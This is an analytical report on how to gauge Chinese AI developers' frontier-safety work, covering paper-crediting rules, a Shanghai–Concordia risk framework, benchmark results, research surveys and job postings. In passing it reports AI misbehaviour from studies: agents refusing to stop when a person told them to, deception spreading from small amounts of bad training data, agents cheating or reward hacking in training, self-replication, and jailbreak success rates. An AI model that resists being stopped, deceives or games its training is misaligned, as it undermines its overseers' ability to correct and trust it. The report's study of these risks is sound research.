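Alibaba may also have contributed to a safety report by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), which tested six recent American and Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and ByteDance's image generator Seedream 4.5. Most of the 21 authors are at Fudan University, but four are listed without an affiliation. One of the four, Yingshui Tan, has the same name as the lead author of Chinese SafetyQA. If this is the same person, and Tan was still at Alibaba, the company took part in a public test of its own model, and counting the listed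 affiliations would not reveal it.

Ma and colleagues used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to remove easy questions from three of their five language benchmarks, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifier to judge most of the answers. This filtering probably made the remaining questions harder for Qwen3-VL, also an Alibaba model, than for its rivals. Qwen3-VL ranked second of four language models on compliance with published rules, at 77.1%, but gave safe answers only 33.4% of the time under jailbreak attacks. Most of the tests concern content safety, so even if Alibaba's role were confirmed, it would add little to the company's record on severe risks.

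Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, appears mainly as a partner. According to AI Safety in China, Ant and Tsinghua wrote a security framework for the OpenClaw agent. Ant also worked with CAICT to test DeepSeek R1's reasoning for sensitive material.

### How the counting rule changes the total

Ten works from 2025 and 2026 show how much depends on the rule. They are not a representative sample. Four are engineering papers about agents that cheat or misbehave in training, which many people would not call safety research.

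| Work | Named first | Company's role | What it examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 safety evaluation | DeepSeek | Published it | Mostly content safety of its own model |
| V4.1-Flash technical report | DeepSeek | Published it | Its own agents' cheating and crashes |
| DSec sandbox platform | DeepSeek | Published it | Containment of agents |
| MiMo-V2.6 technical report | Xiaomi | Published it | Its own agents' cheating |
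| Study of verifiers | Alibaba | Published it | Ways of checking an agent's work |
| Sandbox comparison | Alibaba | Published it | Its own Qwen3.8 and rival models |
| Chinese SafetyQA | Alibaba | Worked with CAICT and Nanjing University | Accuracy of short factual answers |
| Open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues | Concordia AI | Z.ai supplied three of eight contributors | No model |
| OpenClaw security framework | Tsinghua University | Ant Group was a partner | An agent that Ant did not make |
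| Test of R1's reasoning | CAICT | Ant Group was a partner | DeepSeek's model |

Companies get credit for seven of the ten works if only the first affiliation counts, and for all ten if any affiliation counts. Under the second rule, Ant Group rises from zero works to two and Z.ai from zero to one, while DeepSeek and Alibaba stay at three each and Xiaomi at one. Other rules divide the credit for a work, and would give Z.ai three-eighths of the credit for its framework.

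Counting papers by corresponding author works badly here. Tse and colleagues name no corresponding author, so Z.ai's count would stay at zero, and companies often sign technical reports as a team. When a company intern and a professor write a paper together, this rule would usually credit it to the university.

A more generous rule for crediting works to companies adds three to the count, but none of the three tests a model made by the company that gets the credit. Of all ten works, only Alibaba's sandbox comparison tests a company's own model for a tendency closely related to loss of control.

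Counting papers by author would probably miss the most relevant partner work, the assessment of V4-Pro that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia. To find such cases, a researcher has to check who paid for a test and who supplied the model.

Contributor lists can also make companies look more involved than they were. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report on frontier AI safety lists staff of Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent among its members and contributors. But the list includes people who only offered comments, and the writing group came from research institutes, universities and the conference itself. Counting everyone listed as an author would wrongly credit the five companies with writing the report.

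### The framework from Shanghai and Concordia

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes, so its papers are not company work. It has still produced some of the most detailed Chinese research on frontier risks.

The laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a risk-management framework for developers in 2025 and issued version 2.0 in July 2026. Its six stages are identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process. The thresholds are red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a developer needs stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

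Under the framework, how close a model is to a line depends on the setting in which people use it, who or what might cause harm with it, and what it can do. The same skill at finding software flaws is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that a company monitors. Models then fall into a green, yellow or red zone. Ordinary precautions are enough in the green zone, a developer needs extra safeguards and authorisation in the yellow zone, and it may have to restrict development or deployment in the red zone.

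Tse and colleagues adapted this system for open weights. Many of version 2.0's safeguards for the yellow zone, such as checking users' identities and filtering their requests, depend on the developer controlling access, but developers lose that control once people download the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend stricter thresholds for open models and tests of what an attacker could get out of a model after modifying it. A professional team could remove the safeguards once and share the result, so ordinary users wouldn't need the skill to do it themselves.

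The adaptation adds a fourth factor, how well society can withstand the harm, because open models can also help defenders. It sets no numerical threshold of its own and leaves the final decision to a developer's overall judgement. It does not examine loss of control in detail, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows that open release makes that risk worse.

### What the Shanghai laboratory found

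The laboratory applied the original framework in a series of technical reports. In the first report, from July 2025, it assessed models in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research
- self-replication
- collusion between agents

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication or deception. The laboratory had helped set the lines it applied, so the result depends partly on where it put them.

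The February 2026 edition updated five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. Liu and colleagues tested 13 models, eight of them from six Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. They mention DeepSeek in their general description of the models but do not list it among those they tested.

The cyber tests used hacking puzzles, in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, and 32 environments for more complete attacks. In the puzzles, the models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but failed at those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. They often could not recover from their own errors. These results cover models available by the end of January 2026 and are already out of date. In August, Z.ai judged GLM-5.3's hacking skills serious enough to delay releasing its weights.

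In the deception tests, training data with only 1% to 5% bad examples made models dishonest on other subjects. This matters to any company that fine-tunes on user feedback or web material, because it suggests that a small amount of bad data can do broad damage. The researchers also found that agents could pick up unsafe shortcuts from their own memories or reuse unsafe tools, and that reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. Agents that interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

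This is frontier-safety research, but it provides little evidence of what the six companies do. The 2026 edition has 21 authors, all at the laboratory, and they chose models that were already available. Six of the eight Chinese models had open weights, and customers could use the other two through the companies' services. The laboratory also trains its own models, but none was among the 13 tested, so this edition isn't an example of a developer testing its own products either.

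### The Beijing benchmark

Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led a project with an even wider scope, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It divided AI safety into 94 kinds of risk, from privacy and hate speech to self-replication and threats to human survival, and tested 22 models, ten of them from Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The researchers came from the institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and related research bodies, and none listed a company affiliation.

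Most models did well on basic content safety when testers asked harmful questions directly, but they differed more in how well they resisted jailbreaks. Jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% of the time against V3.2-Speciale, a version built for long reasoning. Tong and colleagues think that intensive reasoning training can erode a model's safeguards. The comparison fits that explanation, but a single pair of models is not enough to establish it.

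Moonshot's results show that content scores alone can mislead about a model's overall safety. The jailbreak success rate on content fell from 18% for Kimi K2 to 0.7% for K2.5. But when the researchers asked hazardous science questions directly, with no jailbreak, K2.5 gave unsafe answers more often than K2 did (28.2% against 19.3% in biology, and 24.7% against 8.9% in chemistry). Another AI model judged the answers, and the test did not measure how much they would help someone make a weapon.

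The agent tests checked whether a model would stop when a person told it to. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale failed every time, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 failed 5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2% of the time, so both American and Chinese companies had models with high and low failure rates.

Some of the benchmark's other measures are less convincing. For example, it uses GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to judge whether people could oversee a model on difficult tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had a violation rate of 95% on this measure, while Qwen2.5-72B, an older and much weaker model, had a rate of only 20%. This gap is unlikely to reflect a real difference in how well people could oversee the two models.

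### From paper to released model

A joint paper would be much better evidence for the invisible-work hypothesis if a company then used the paper's method in a released model. The company might show this by citing the paper in a technical report, or by publishing the safeguard with the weights and explaining where it came from. There is no sign that a company has used any of the four joint works in the table this way. This is not strong evidence that companies ignore the research, because they rarely explain where each part of their training came from.

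The framework that Z.ai helped to write comes closest, but Tse and colleagues published it three months after the staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, which they present as an example of good conduct. They cite Z.ai's launch-day post for their statement that the company finished its safety evaluations before publishing the weights. That post could show what the company planned to do, but not what its evaluations found.

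Z.ai helped write the framework, a detailed standard for open-weight developers, but has not shown that it meets that standard. The framework describes testing under adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers retrain a model as an attacker might, as a necessary step before releasing weights. In its survey answers, Z.ai had reported fine-tuning tests only for deceptive alignment and autonomy, not for biological, chemical or cyber risks. Z.ai does not promise in the framework to follow it on future models, and the company has not published a separate safety framework that binds it.

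It is also unclear whether work from the state laboratories reaches products. Liu and colleagues developed both tests and defences. In one defence, an attacking AI and a defending AI compete to find and fix vulnerabilities. Another cut models' susceptibility to manipulation by up to 62% without reducing their general capability. Companies could adopt these methods, but there is no indication that any of the six whose models the laboratory tested has done so.

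Moonshot filtered cyber material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a better example of a known research idea being used in a released model. Tse and colleagues consider filtering out dangerous material one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, because an attacker cannot simply restore knowledge the model never learned. They warn that an attacker can still supply the missing information when using the model. The studies they cite for the method include one from Anthropic, and there is no evidence that Moonshot took the idea from a Chinese university partner.

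Companies and universities use each other's benchmarks and testing tools more visibly. For example, DeepSeek used public benchmarks for R1, and the Fudan researchers used Alibaba's classifier, but these examples mostly concern harmful content.

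## Surveys that map Chinese safety research

A single paper can show that a kind of work exists, but not how much of it there is. Researchers estimate the amount with a systematic map, which collects every paper that meets fixed criteria and sorts them by topic and institution. The main map of Chinese work is Concordia AI's series *State of AI Safety in China*, whose database now gains 50 to 60 papers on frontier safety a month. That is a lot of research, but the total includes papers from universities and state laboratories as well as any from developers.

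### How to build a map

A mapmaker has to settle four things:

1. where to search, for example preprint sites, conference proceedings and Chinese journal databases
2. what makes something a safety paper, which could depend on keywords, on the works it cites or on a reader's judgement
3. what makes a paper Chinese, such as having any author, the lead author or most of the authors at a Chinese institution
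4. how to sort the papers by topic and institution, and how to avoid counting the same work twice

Keyword searches are the quickest way to find safety papers, but they return some irrelevant papers and miss some relevant ones. A search for "safety" would find Chinese SafetyQA, which tests factual accuracy, and could easily miss DeepSeek's paper on its sandbox platform. Someone who read both papers would classify them correctly, but reading takes much longer.

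The nationality rule matters because many Chinese researchers work abroad and many papers have authors in several countries. A paper by a Chinese doctoral student at an American university counts as Chinese if the rule classifies papers by author, but not if it classifies them by institution. Joint papers also raise the problem, discussed above, of which institution to credit.

Double counting is a smaller problem. *Evaluation Faking*, a Chinese paper on whether models behave differently when they notice they are being tested, came out in May 2025 and was revised in 2026, so a careless count would include it twice. Another group published an attack on robot-control models in November 2025 and a defence against such attacks in April 2026. These papers are arguably one project, so counting papers can overstate the amount of research.

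### Concordia's counts

Concordia published an early edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, in May 2024. It covered papers from April 2023 onwards that dealt with frontier models and had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. The last criterion excludes a paper with only one Beijing-based author out of twenty, but deciding what counts as substantial still takes judgment.

Concordia found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months and named 11 key research groups that had written a substantial portion of them. It also saw growing work on "unlearning" (making a trained model lose particular knowledge), on the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and on tests of power-seeking and self-awareness. A few months later, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) treated the growing number of papers as one sign that China was taking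 catastrophic risks more seriously. He thought the concern had started among elite scientists and was beginning to reach senior policymakers.

The 2026 edition, by Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, covers July 2025 to June 2026. Concordia AI announced it on 14 July 2026, together with a website for exploring its database of papers and research groups. The figure of 50 to 60 papers a month is from that website, as reported by Nathan Labenz in *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast he hosts, The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz, who spent two weeks in China that July, adds that the database has only a couple of papers a month for 2023.

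If Concordia's rules stayed the same, monthly output has roughly quadrupled since early 2024, doubling about every 15 months. But the rules may have changed. The 2024 average covers six months starting in late 2023, when output was supposedly still a couple of papers a month. Either Chinese groups suddenly began publishing far more around the end of 2023, or the current database applies a stricter rule to early papers than the 2024 report did. Chinese researchers also publish more about AI in general than they used to, so the increase does not show that safety takes up a larger share of their work.

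For comparison, Labenz asked chatbots how many safety papers the United States or the English-speaking world produces each month, and they gave estimates between 50 and a few hundred. He concluded that American output was several times larger than Chinese output but not ten times larger. The estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion, since the lowest would put the two countries level. The chatbots also did not apply Concordia's rules, so a proper comparison would require someone to screen American papers the way Concordia screens Chinese ones.

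### Universities, state laboratories and companies

The Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*. The laboratory has a programme on safe and trustworthy AI, and in 2026 it released a safety platform called Shu'an (书安). It is state-owned but also trains its own InternLM models, so a survey could classify it as either a state institution or a developer.

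Most of the other papers probably come from universities. Independent non-profits did much of the early AI safety work in the United States. The Cognitive Revolution reports that China has no such sector and that professors do the equivalent research there. Labenz names eight Chinese papers to illustrate the range of topics, which include self-replication, deception, attacks on robots and the internal parts of a model that produce safe behaviour. The only institution he links to them is the Shanghai AI Laboratory. He doesn't attribute any to a company, though eight papers is a small sample from a database that gains several hundred a year.

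Concordia also reviewed what ten major Chinese companies disclose about safety, which is a more direct way to study companies than counting papers. Labenz reports that five of the ten had recently published a safety evaluation along with a model. Those five did not do so for every release.

Concordia's finding that half of companies have published at least one evaluation could describe the same behaviour as SemiAnalysis's finding that 3.6% of releases had published results. If five companies each published results for about six models and the rest published none, that would roughly account for the 31 releases SemiAnalysis found among 857. This is only an illustration, because the two reviews cover different periods and slightly different numbers of companies. SemiAnalysis's figure is more relevant to the threshold set out earlier, under which a developer tests every flagship model before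 launch, because it shows how regularly companies publish evaluations.

Labenz got the impression that established groups such as Alibaba, Ant Group and Tencent were more inclined to do safety work than start-ups racing to catch up. Published work doesn't fit that pattern very well, since DeepSeek and Z.ai, which both began as start-ups, have disclosed more about severe risks than Tencent has. His impression came from private conversations, so the large companies may do work they don't publish, or they may just be better at talking about it.

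### Maps made outside China

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown's CSET, takes a different approach from Concordia. *R&D insights at lightning speed* introduces ETO's Map of Science, which collects research literature from around the world and in every field. The map groups articles into clusters by how they cite one another, and users can filter the clusters by subject or country. ETO suggests using the map to find, for example, the hottest topics in Chinese AI research.

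Citations can reveal connections that keywords don't. *R²AI*, a 2025 paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites a well-known Western proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" in its opening paragraph. If the rest of its references are similar, a citation map would probably place it near that literature regardless of its title. DeepSeek's sandbox paper, however, would probably appear among papers on computing systems, since engineers mostly cite other engineers.

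*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by Elmgren and Guest published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, maps institutions instead of papers. It therefore includes some work that a paper count undervalues, such as OpenCompass, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's widely used platform for evaluating models, which includes safety benchmarks made by other groups. A paper count gives a platform that many developers use no more weight than a benchmark nobody uses.

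| Survey | What it counts or sorts | What qualifies | What makes an entry Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia's database | Papers | Work on frontier safety | A substantial contribution from Chinese authors (2024 rule) |
| ETO's Map of Science | Articles in all fields | Being in the research literature | The location of an author's institution |
| IAPS's survey | Institutions | Work like that of a Western safety institute | A link to the Chinese government |
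| SemiAnalysis's review | Model releases | A safety result for that model | Release by one of nine Chinese companies |

These rules could produce very different totals even when each is applied correctly. A general map that counted privacy, bias and toxicity as safety would include far more Chinese papers than Concordia counts. Yang Weiping's content-safety benchmark, for example, would qualify under the broad definition but perhaps not under a strict frontier rule. Counting a paper for every country with an author on it raises the Chinese total further and puts some papers in both the Chinese and the American totals.

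Some surveys now use an AI model to read the papers. *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a catalogue that a former quantitative trader built this way and used to find datasets for a project on red-teaming Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A model can read thousands of papers cheaply, which would make it practical to screen engineering papers for safety content. But the trader is certain that some papers are missing, especially from 2020 and 2021, and relies on readers to submit them. That works better for English papers the forum's readers know than for Chinese papers they have never heard of.

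### Work that the maps leave out

The surveys obviously omit unpublished work, such as a presentation Labenz described on The Cognitive Revolution. He saw it at an event around the Shanghai conference in July 2026. It concerned "mixture of experts" models, which have many components but use only some at a time. The researchers proposed confining hazardous knowledge to particular components, so that a developer could switch off or remove them. This would be very useful for open-weight models, because a company could publish most of a model and withhold the dangerous part. Labenz noticed that the proposal closely resembled work by Anthropic and the American company AE Studio.

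Labenz could not find the paper online, and further searches in English and Chinese also found nothing. He expects the researchers to publish it, which would mean they are not keeping the work secret. The case shows that serious Chinese research can exist before any survey includes it. It does not show that a developer was behind the work, because Labenz doesn't say where the researchers are employed.

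Surveys can also miss new institutions. Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University a few days before the conference. Speakers cited research centres in London and Berkeley as models for the hub, and researchers presented work inspired by Western groups such as METR and Apollo Research. The only account of the launch he could find afterwards was in Chinese. A survey of institutions based on English sources would have missed the hub, and a survey of papers will include it only once its researchers publish.

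Maps of papers also leave out most documents that exist only in Chinese, and how much this matters depends on the type of document. Journal articles belong in such a map and can be included if the mapmaker searches Chinese databases. The standards and institute reports discussed earlier would be borderline cases. It is reasonable to leave government guidance out of a research count, even when it concerns AI safety and many people read it. One example is the guide to the OpenClaw agent that China's Ministry of State Security issued in March 2026 and called a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". AI Safety in China reports that the title became a topic with more than a million views on the social network RedNote.

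For developers, the most important omission is safety work inside papers about a model's capabilities. Colville found the developers' accounts of reward hacking in such papers. A map that gives each paper one topic would file DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash under language models or agents, and would not count its passages on misbehaviour as safety work. This rule undercounts university work less, because a professor who studies reward hacking usually writes a paper about it. Maps of safety papers are therefore likely to understate companies' share of the work, though much of what the maps leave out is the ordinary engineering described earlier.

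Companies also produce safety work other than papers, which a search of research literature would not find. Colville reports that Z.ai has withdrawn its public ledger of software vulnerabilities and now plans to publish such findings through state vulnerability databases.

### Who makes the maps

Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, works with several of the institutions it counts. Its partners and clients include Z.ai, DeepSeek and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a major contributor to its database. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, spoke about Chinese safety work in an earlier podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*.

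These ties give Concordia better knowledge of the field than most outsiders have. They also give it reasons to present the field as active, since it depends on good relations with these institutions and on foreign interest in Chinese safety work. But Concordia has published unflattering findings too. For example, it found that half of the ten companies it reviewed had not released an evaluation with a model. Anyone who doubts the paper count can look through the entries on its website, though it is harder to check whether any papers are missing.

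Money is harder to trace. ChinaTalk describes China's independent safety organisations as generally thinly staffed or financially opaque. It says few donors support them, partly because a 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner. According to research by Shawn Shieh that ChinaTalk cites, many Chinese non-profits went from raising 80–90% of their money abroad to raising 80–90% of it in China in the following years. Domestic donors mostly give to established causes such as health and education. As a result, few independent groups in China could afford to build a second map and check Concordia's.

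ETO has less of a stake in how much safety research China does, because its map covers all of science. Its parent, CSET, began with a large grant from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the Western work on AI safety. That funding might influence which topics CSET's analysts study, but it would have little effect on the map, which groups articles automatically by citation. ETO's coverage of Chinese-language journals probably affects its total for Chinese safety research more than its funding does.

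### Two claims that need separate tests

Labenz says that one large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to read and report on American AI safety discussions every day. He knows of little similar Western effort to follow Chinese discussions. Concordia's database makes this failure to read easy to correct, since anyone can now look up hundreds of Chinese safety papers. Chinese safety research as a whole is therefore not hidden from Western observers, although many of them may not have looked.

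The invisible-work hypothesis is about developers, so the total number of papers from the whole country hardly tests it. The growth since 2024 could look the same whether developers wrote none of the papers or one in twenty, which would be 30 to 36 papers a year at the current rate.

A more useful map would record whether a company contributed to each paper, whose model the researchers tested, and whether they tested it before release. It would also need to cover technical reports and model cards, where developers report much of their safety work. Finding many dangerous-capability tests of unreleased models that Western reviews had overlooked would strongly support the hypothesis, while finding few would count against the version in which the work is public but unread.

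## Job postings and safety teams as evidence

A company that keeps its test results private still needs people to run the tests, and it usually has to tell applicants what the work is. Job postings are therefore one of the better ways to check whether Chinese developers test for severe risks without publishing the results. The clearest evidence comes from ByteDance and dates only from October 2026.

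### How to read a posting

Job titles and team names are a poor guide to whether a company does frontier-safety work. Baidu has advertised for graduates to work on "alignment optimization", but it lists this with pre-training, fine-tuning and other ordinary steps in building a language model. An older ByteDance web page says its Alignment team worked on instruction tuning and reward models. These methods teach a model to answer the way people want, and a company needs them to sell a chatbot whether or not it worries that the model could help someone build weapons.

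The ambiguity of *anquan* affects job postings too. ByteDance's *Large Model Application Algorithm Research Scientist* (2025) calls one team both "Content Security" and "Content Safety" in a single line. The team builds systems that spot threats to users of ByteDance's international products, so the job is in content safety whichever name is used.

Four details are more useful than the title:

- **Duties.** The person might design tests, train models, review content or write policy.
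- **Risks.** A posting that mentions biological weapons or deception is much better evidence than one that mentions only "responsible AI".
- **Team.** Staff in the model team can change how the company trains a model, while a compliance department may see only the finished product.
- **Subject.** The work may concern content review, cybersecurity or the model's behaviour. Cybersecurity needs a closer look, because the person might protect the company's own systems, make a model better at hacking, or measure whether its hacking skills are dangerous.

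OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is a clear example of a frontier-safety job posting. OpenAI wants the team to "identify, quantify, and understand future AGI misalignment risks" and to build demonstrations of how AI systems can go wrong. The team is part of Safety Systems, the department that works on releasing OpenAI's most capable models responsibly.

### Chinese-language postings

Few Chinese-language postings for safety jobs at the main developers are easy to find. A simple web search turns up none at DeepSeek or Z.ai. This is weak evidence that the jobs don't exist, since companies take postings down once they fill the jobs, and search engines may not cover recruitment sites well.

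The Chinese postings that do turn up need their duties checked, because job titles can mislead. In March 2026 DeepSeek advertised for a 测试开发工程师, or "test development engineer", whose job is to test the company's apps and website for faults, not to test what a model can do. The same page lists DeepSeek's eight newest vacancies. Three are for work on AI agents, and none has "safety" in its title. One is for an expert in evaluating agent data, which could include safety tests, but the title alone isn't enough to tell. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) counted 17 openings that month, so the list is also incomplete.

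DeepSeek began a much larger recruitment drive in June, promising to at least double the size of every department. The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) examined the new vacancies, which covered more than 30 categories. One posting, for a "Code Agent Data Engineer", included a special project on cybersecurity. DeepSeek wanted people with "an attacker's perspective" who could write code to exploit software flaws and train agents to find such flaws.

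The DeepSeek posting is mainly for work to make a model better at hacking. But DeepSeek also wanted these engineers to design tasks to measure the model's performance, which could also show whether its hacking skills had become dangerous. DeepSeek's December policy requires it to evaluate cyber risks before releasing the weights of some models, so engineers hired to improve a coding agent could end up doing frontier-safety work. The posting gave no further details of the project's purpose, so for now it is evidence of work on cyber capabilities rather than safety.

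The Strategist also mentions openings in DeepSeek's legal, human resources and finance teams, but none in safety. The article was about DeepSeek's commercial plans, though, and did not claim to list every vacancy.

Even a company that specialises in *anquan* may be hiring for something other than frontier safety. RealAI (2025), which Tsinghua University's AI institute helped launch in 2018, sells safety products to ministries and state-owned companies. Its Chinese-language posting for computer-vision engineers listed duties including detecting AI-generated media, "算法与数据安全" (algorithm and data security) and "内容审核" (content review). These duties concern content and data security, and RealAI isn't a frontier developer, so the posting provides little evidence about the companies in the dispute.

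### ByteDance's data and safety department

In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety. According to TechNode, it has the same rank as Seed, the division that builds ByteDance's foundation models.

The press accounts describe less safety work than the department's name suggests. TechNode reports that the department grew out of a global data team that ByteDance established in 2023. Its work includes finding and cleaning data, generating synthetic data, setting data standards and evaluating data quality. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, work that is closer to content moderation than to research on weapons risks.

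Counting everyone in this department as safety staff would be a serious mistake. KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* cites a report that more than 1,000 people at ByteDance helped evaluate data for Seedance, its video-generation model. This work improves the videos, and most of it probably has no bearing on severe risks.

The department does some safety work, however. ByteDance's *Model Safety Analyst*, an undated posting for a job in Singapore, describes evaluating and red-teaming Seed's models, training them to behave more safely and developing safety policy. The company warns applicants that they may see hate speech, violence, and material about self-harm or child safety. It prefers degrees in subjects such as law, public policy and philosophy, and does not ask for knowledge of biology or hacking. The job is therefore mainly about content safety,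 although the posting's reference to "emerging risks" could cover more.

Another ByteDance advertisement, for a red-teaming analyst, is slightly more relevant to frontier safety. It lists knowledge of "emerging safety and alignment challenges" in frontier systems as a preferred qualification, but this does not show what the analyst would test.

The safety work also began before the department had its present name. An earlier ByteDance posting for Seed's Global Data Team describes nearly the same safety-evaluation duties as the Singapore job. The two postings probably describe the same team before and after a reorganisation, so counting postings could overstate the number of safety teams.

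### Seed's alignment and preparedness team

In October 2026 ByteDance's Seed announced a separate department called Seed Model–Alignment & Preparedness. The job posting for the department's researchers is the clearest evidence of frontier-safety hiring at any of the seven developers. The researchers would work with outside specialists or other experts to test for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would also train agents to avoid deception, reward hacking and unauthorised actions, and build systems that look for warning signs in a model's reasoning and internal activity.

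ByteDance wants this team to provide evidence that guides decisions about developing and deploying models. That goes some way towards the threshold set out earlier, under which a bad test result can delay or change a launch. But the posting does not give the team the power to stop a launch, and decision-makers can ignore its evidence.

ByteDance's AI safety and alignment team should benefit from its position in the company. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that the team's head, Yan Lin, answers directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. According to TechNode, an earlier reorganisation of Seed created four first-level departments covering training data, reinforcement learning, and products for work and chat, but none for safety.

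ByteDance Seed is recruiting ten researchers from around the world for an AI safety team, according to its recruitment page. IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* reports that this is a first round of hiring, with jobs in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. The posting offers a base salary of $254,400 to $588,000 a year. ByteDance has also promised the researchers computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. That promise may matter more than the number of recruits, because testing large models and training safer agents both take a lot of computing power.

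The new department will include new recruits, but Lianhe Zaobao reports that Seed's existing Responsible AI team and some members of its Chat team will also transfer to it. ByteDance therefore had people working on model safety before it announced the department, as the internal version of the invisible-work hypothesis would predict.

It is less clear what they worked on. ByteDance's *Research Scientist* posting for the Responsible AI team describes research to make AI models and agents more reliable, safe and trustworthy. That could include tests for severe risks, but it could equally mean reducing bias or false answers. The new department is good evidence of what ByteDance intends to do from October 2026, but much weaker evidence of what it did before launching earlier Doubao models.

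Outsiders noticed ByteDance's department almost immediately. Reuters covered it, and Concordia AI's English newsletter listed it among its topics on 15 October. But ByteDance was recruiting abroad and wanted publicity, so another company might build such a team more quietly.

The table classifies the main postings by their duties.

| Posting | Main work | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, test engineer | Testing apps and the website | Ordinary software work |
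| DeepSeek, code agent data engineer | Training and measuring hacking skills | Cyber capability, with a possible safety use |
| Baidu, language-model engineer | Building and tuning models | Ordinary model development |
| RealAI, computer-vision engineer | Detecting AI-generated media and reviewing content | Content and data security |
| ByteDance, content-security researcher | Finding threats to users | Content safety |
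| ByteDance, model safety analyst | Evaluating and red-teaming models | Mainly content safety |
| ByteDance, alignment and preparedness researcher | Testing dangerous capabilities and training safer agents | Frontier safety |

### Safety staff outside the model team

Lianhe Zaobao reports that Chinese model developers have mostly left safety and alignment to company-wide compliance systems. It describes Seed as the first frontier laboratory in China to create a separate safety and alignment department. Z.ai had already told the Future of Life Institute about its Safety Center, so Seed was first only if a team focused on immediate product safety doesn't count.

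Lianhe Zaobao does not describe Alibaba's arrangements. If Alibaba follows the general pattern, its Qwen team builds the models while a company-wide security team handles content rules, filings and attacks on products. Anyone who checked only Qwen's vacancies would miss most of the company's safety staff. Including the security team's vacancies would capture those staff, but probably also many people who work on content moderation and network security.

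Under such a division, a central security team could test a finished model for dangerous capabilities, but it would need the Qwen team's cooperation to change the training or see early versions. The separation can't be complete, though, since the Qwen team itself published the study of how agents exploit flawed rewards.

### Headcounts and author lists

Z.ai had more than 800 staff by mid-2025, according to The Strategist, which links to a Hong Kong stock exchange filing. If its Safety Center has about ten technical staff, as its answer of "10+" suggests, that is roughly one employee in 80. This is only a rough guide because the two numbers come from different dates and the center may be somewhat larger. It also leaves out any model developers who run safety tests as part of their normal work.

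DeepSeek is much smaller. The Strategist puts its staff at fewer than 200 people in February 2025 and about 100 more by July 2026, compared with a reported figure of about 2,500 at Anthropic. With the same share of safety staff as Z.ai, DeepSeek would have had about four. Four people could run public benchmarks or manage an outside assessment like the one DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia, but they would struggle to test every flagship model for all the risks in DeepSeek's December policy without help.

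That help could come from colleagues without a safety title. The paper on DeepSeek's sandbox platform has more than 130 authors, a large number for a company of its size, but the list doesn't show how many worked on containing agents and how many on making the platform fast.

A lack of safety job postings is also weak evidence that a company does no safety work. DeepSeek published a framework covering weapons and loss of control in December 2026, although no safety posting had drawn attention to such work. It may have moved existing staff, recruited through personal contacts or relied on outside testers. A long absence of postings would be stronger evidence at a company the size of Alibaba or Tencent, which would find it harder to staff a serious testing programme without advertising. Confirming one would require saving the companies' Chinese job postings regularly for at least a year, including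 those from their central security departments.

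## What outside tests of the models show about hidden work

Safety work that changes a model should show in how the model behaves. If a company trains a model not to help with cyberattacks and checks that the training worked, the released version should refuse such requests more often than a model without that training. Anyone can test an open-weight model for that difference, even if the developer publishes nothing about its safety work.

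Outside testers can detect only the safety work that a developer applied to the model. A developer might test its model on questions about pathogens, decide that the risk is acceptable and release the model unchanged. The model would then behave as if nobody had tested it. Weak safeguards are therefore fairly good evidence that a developer did not apply protections, but poor evidence that it did no testing.

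### The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2

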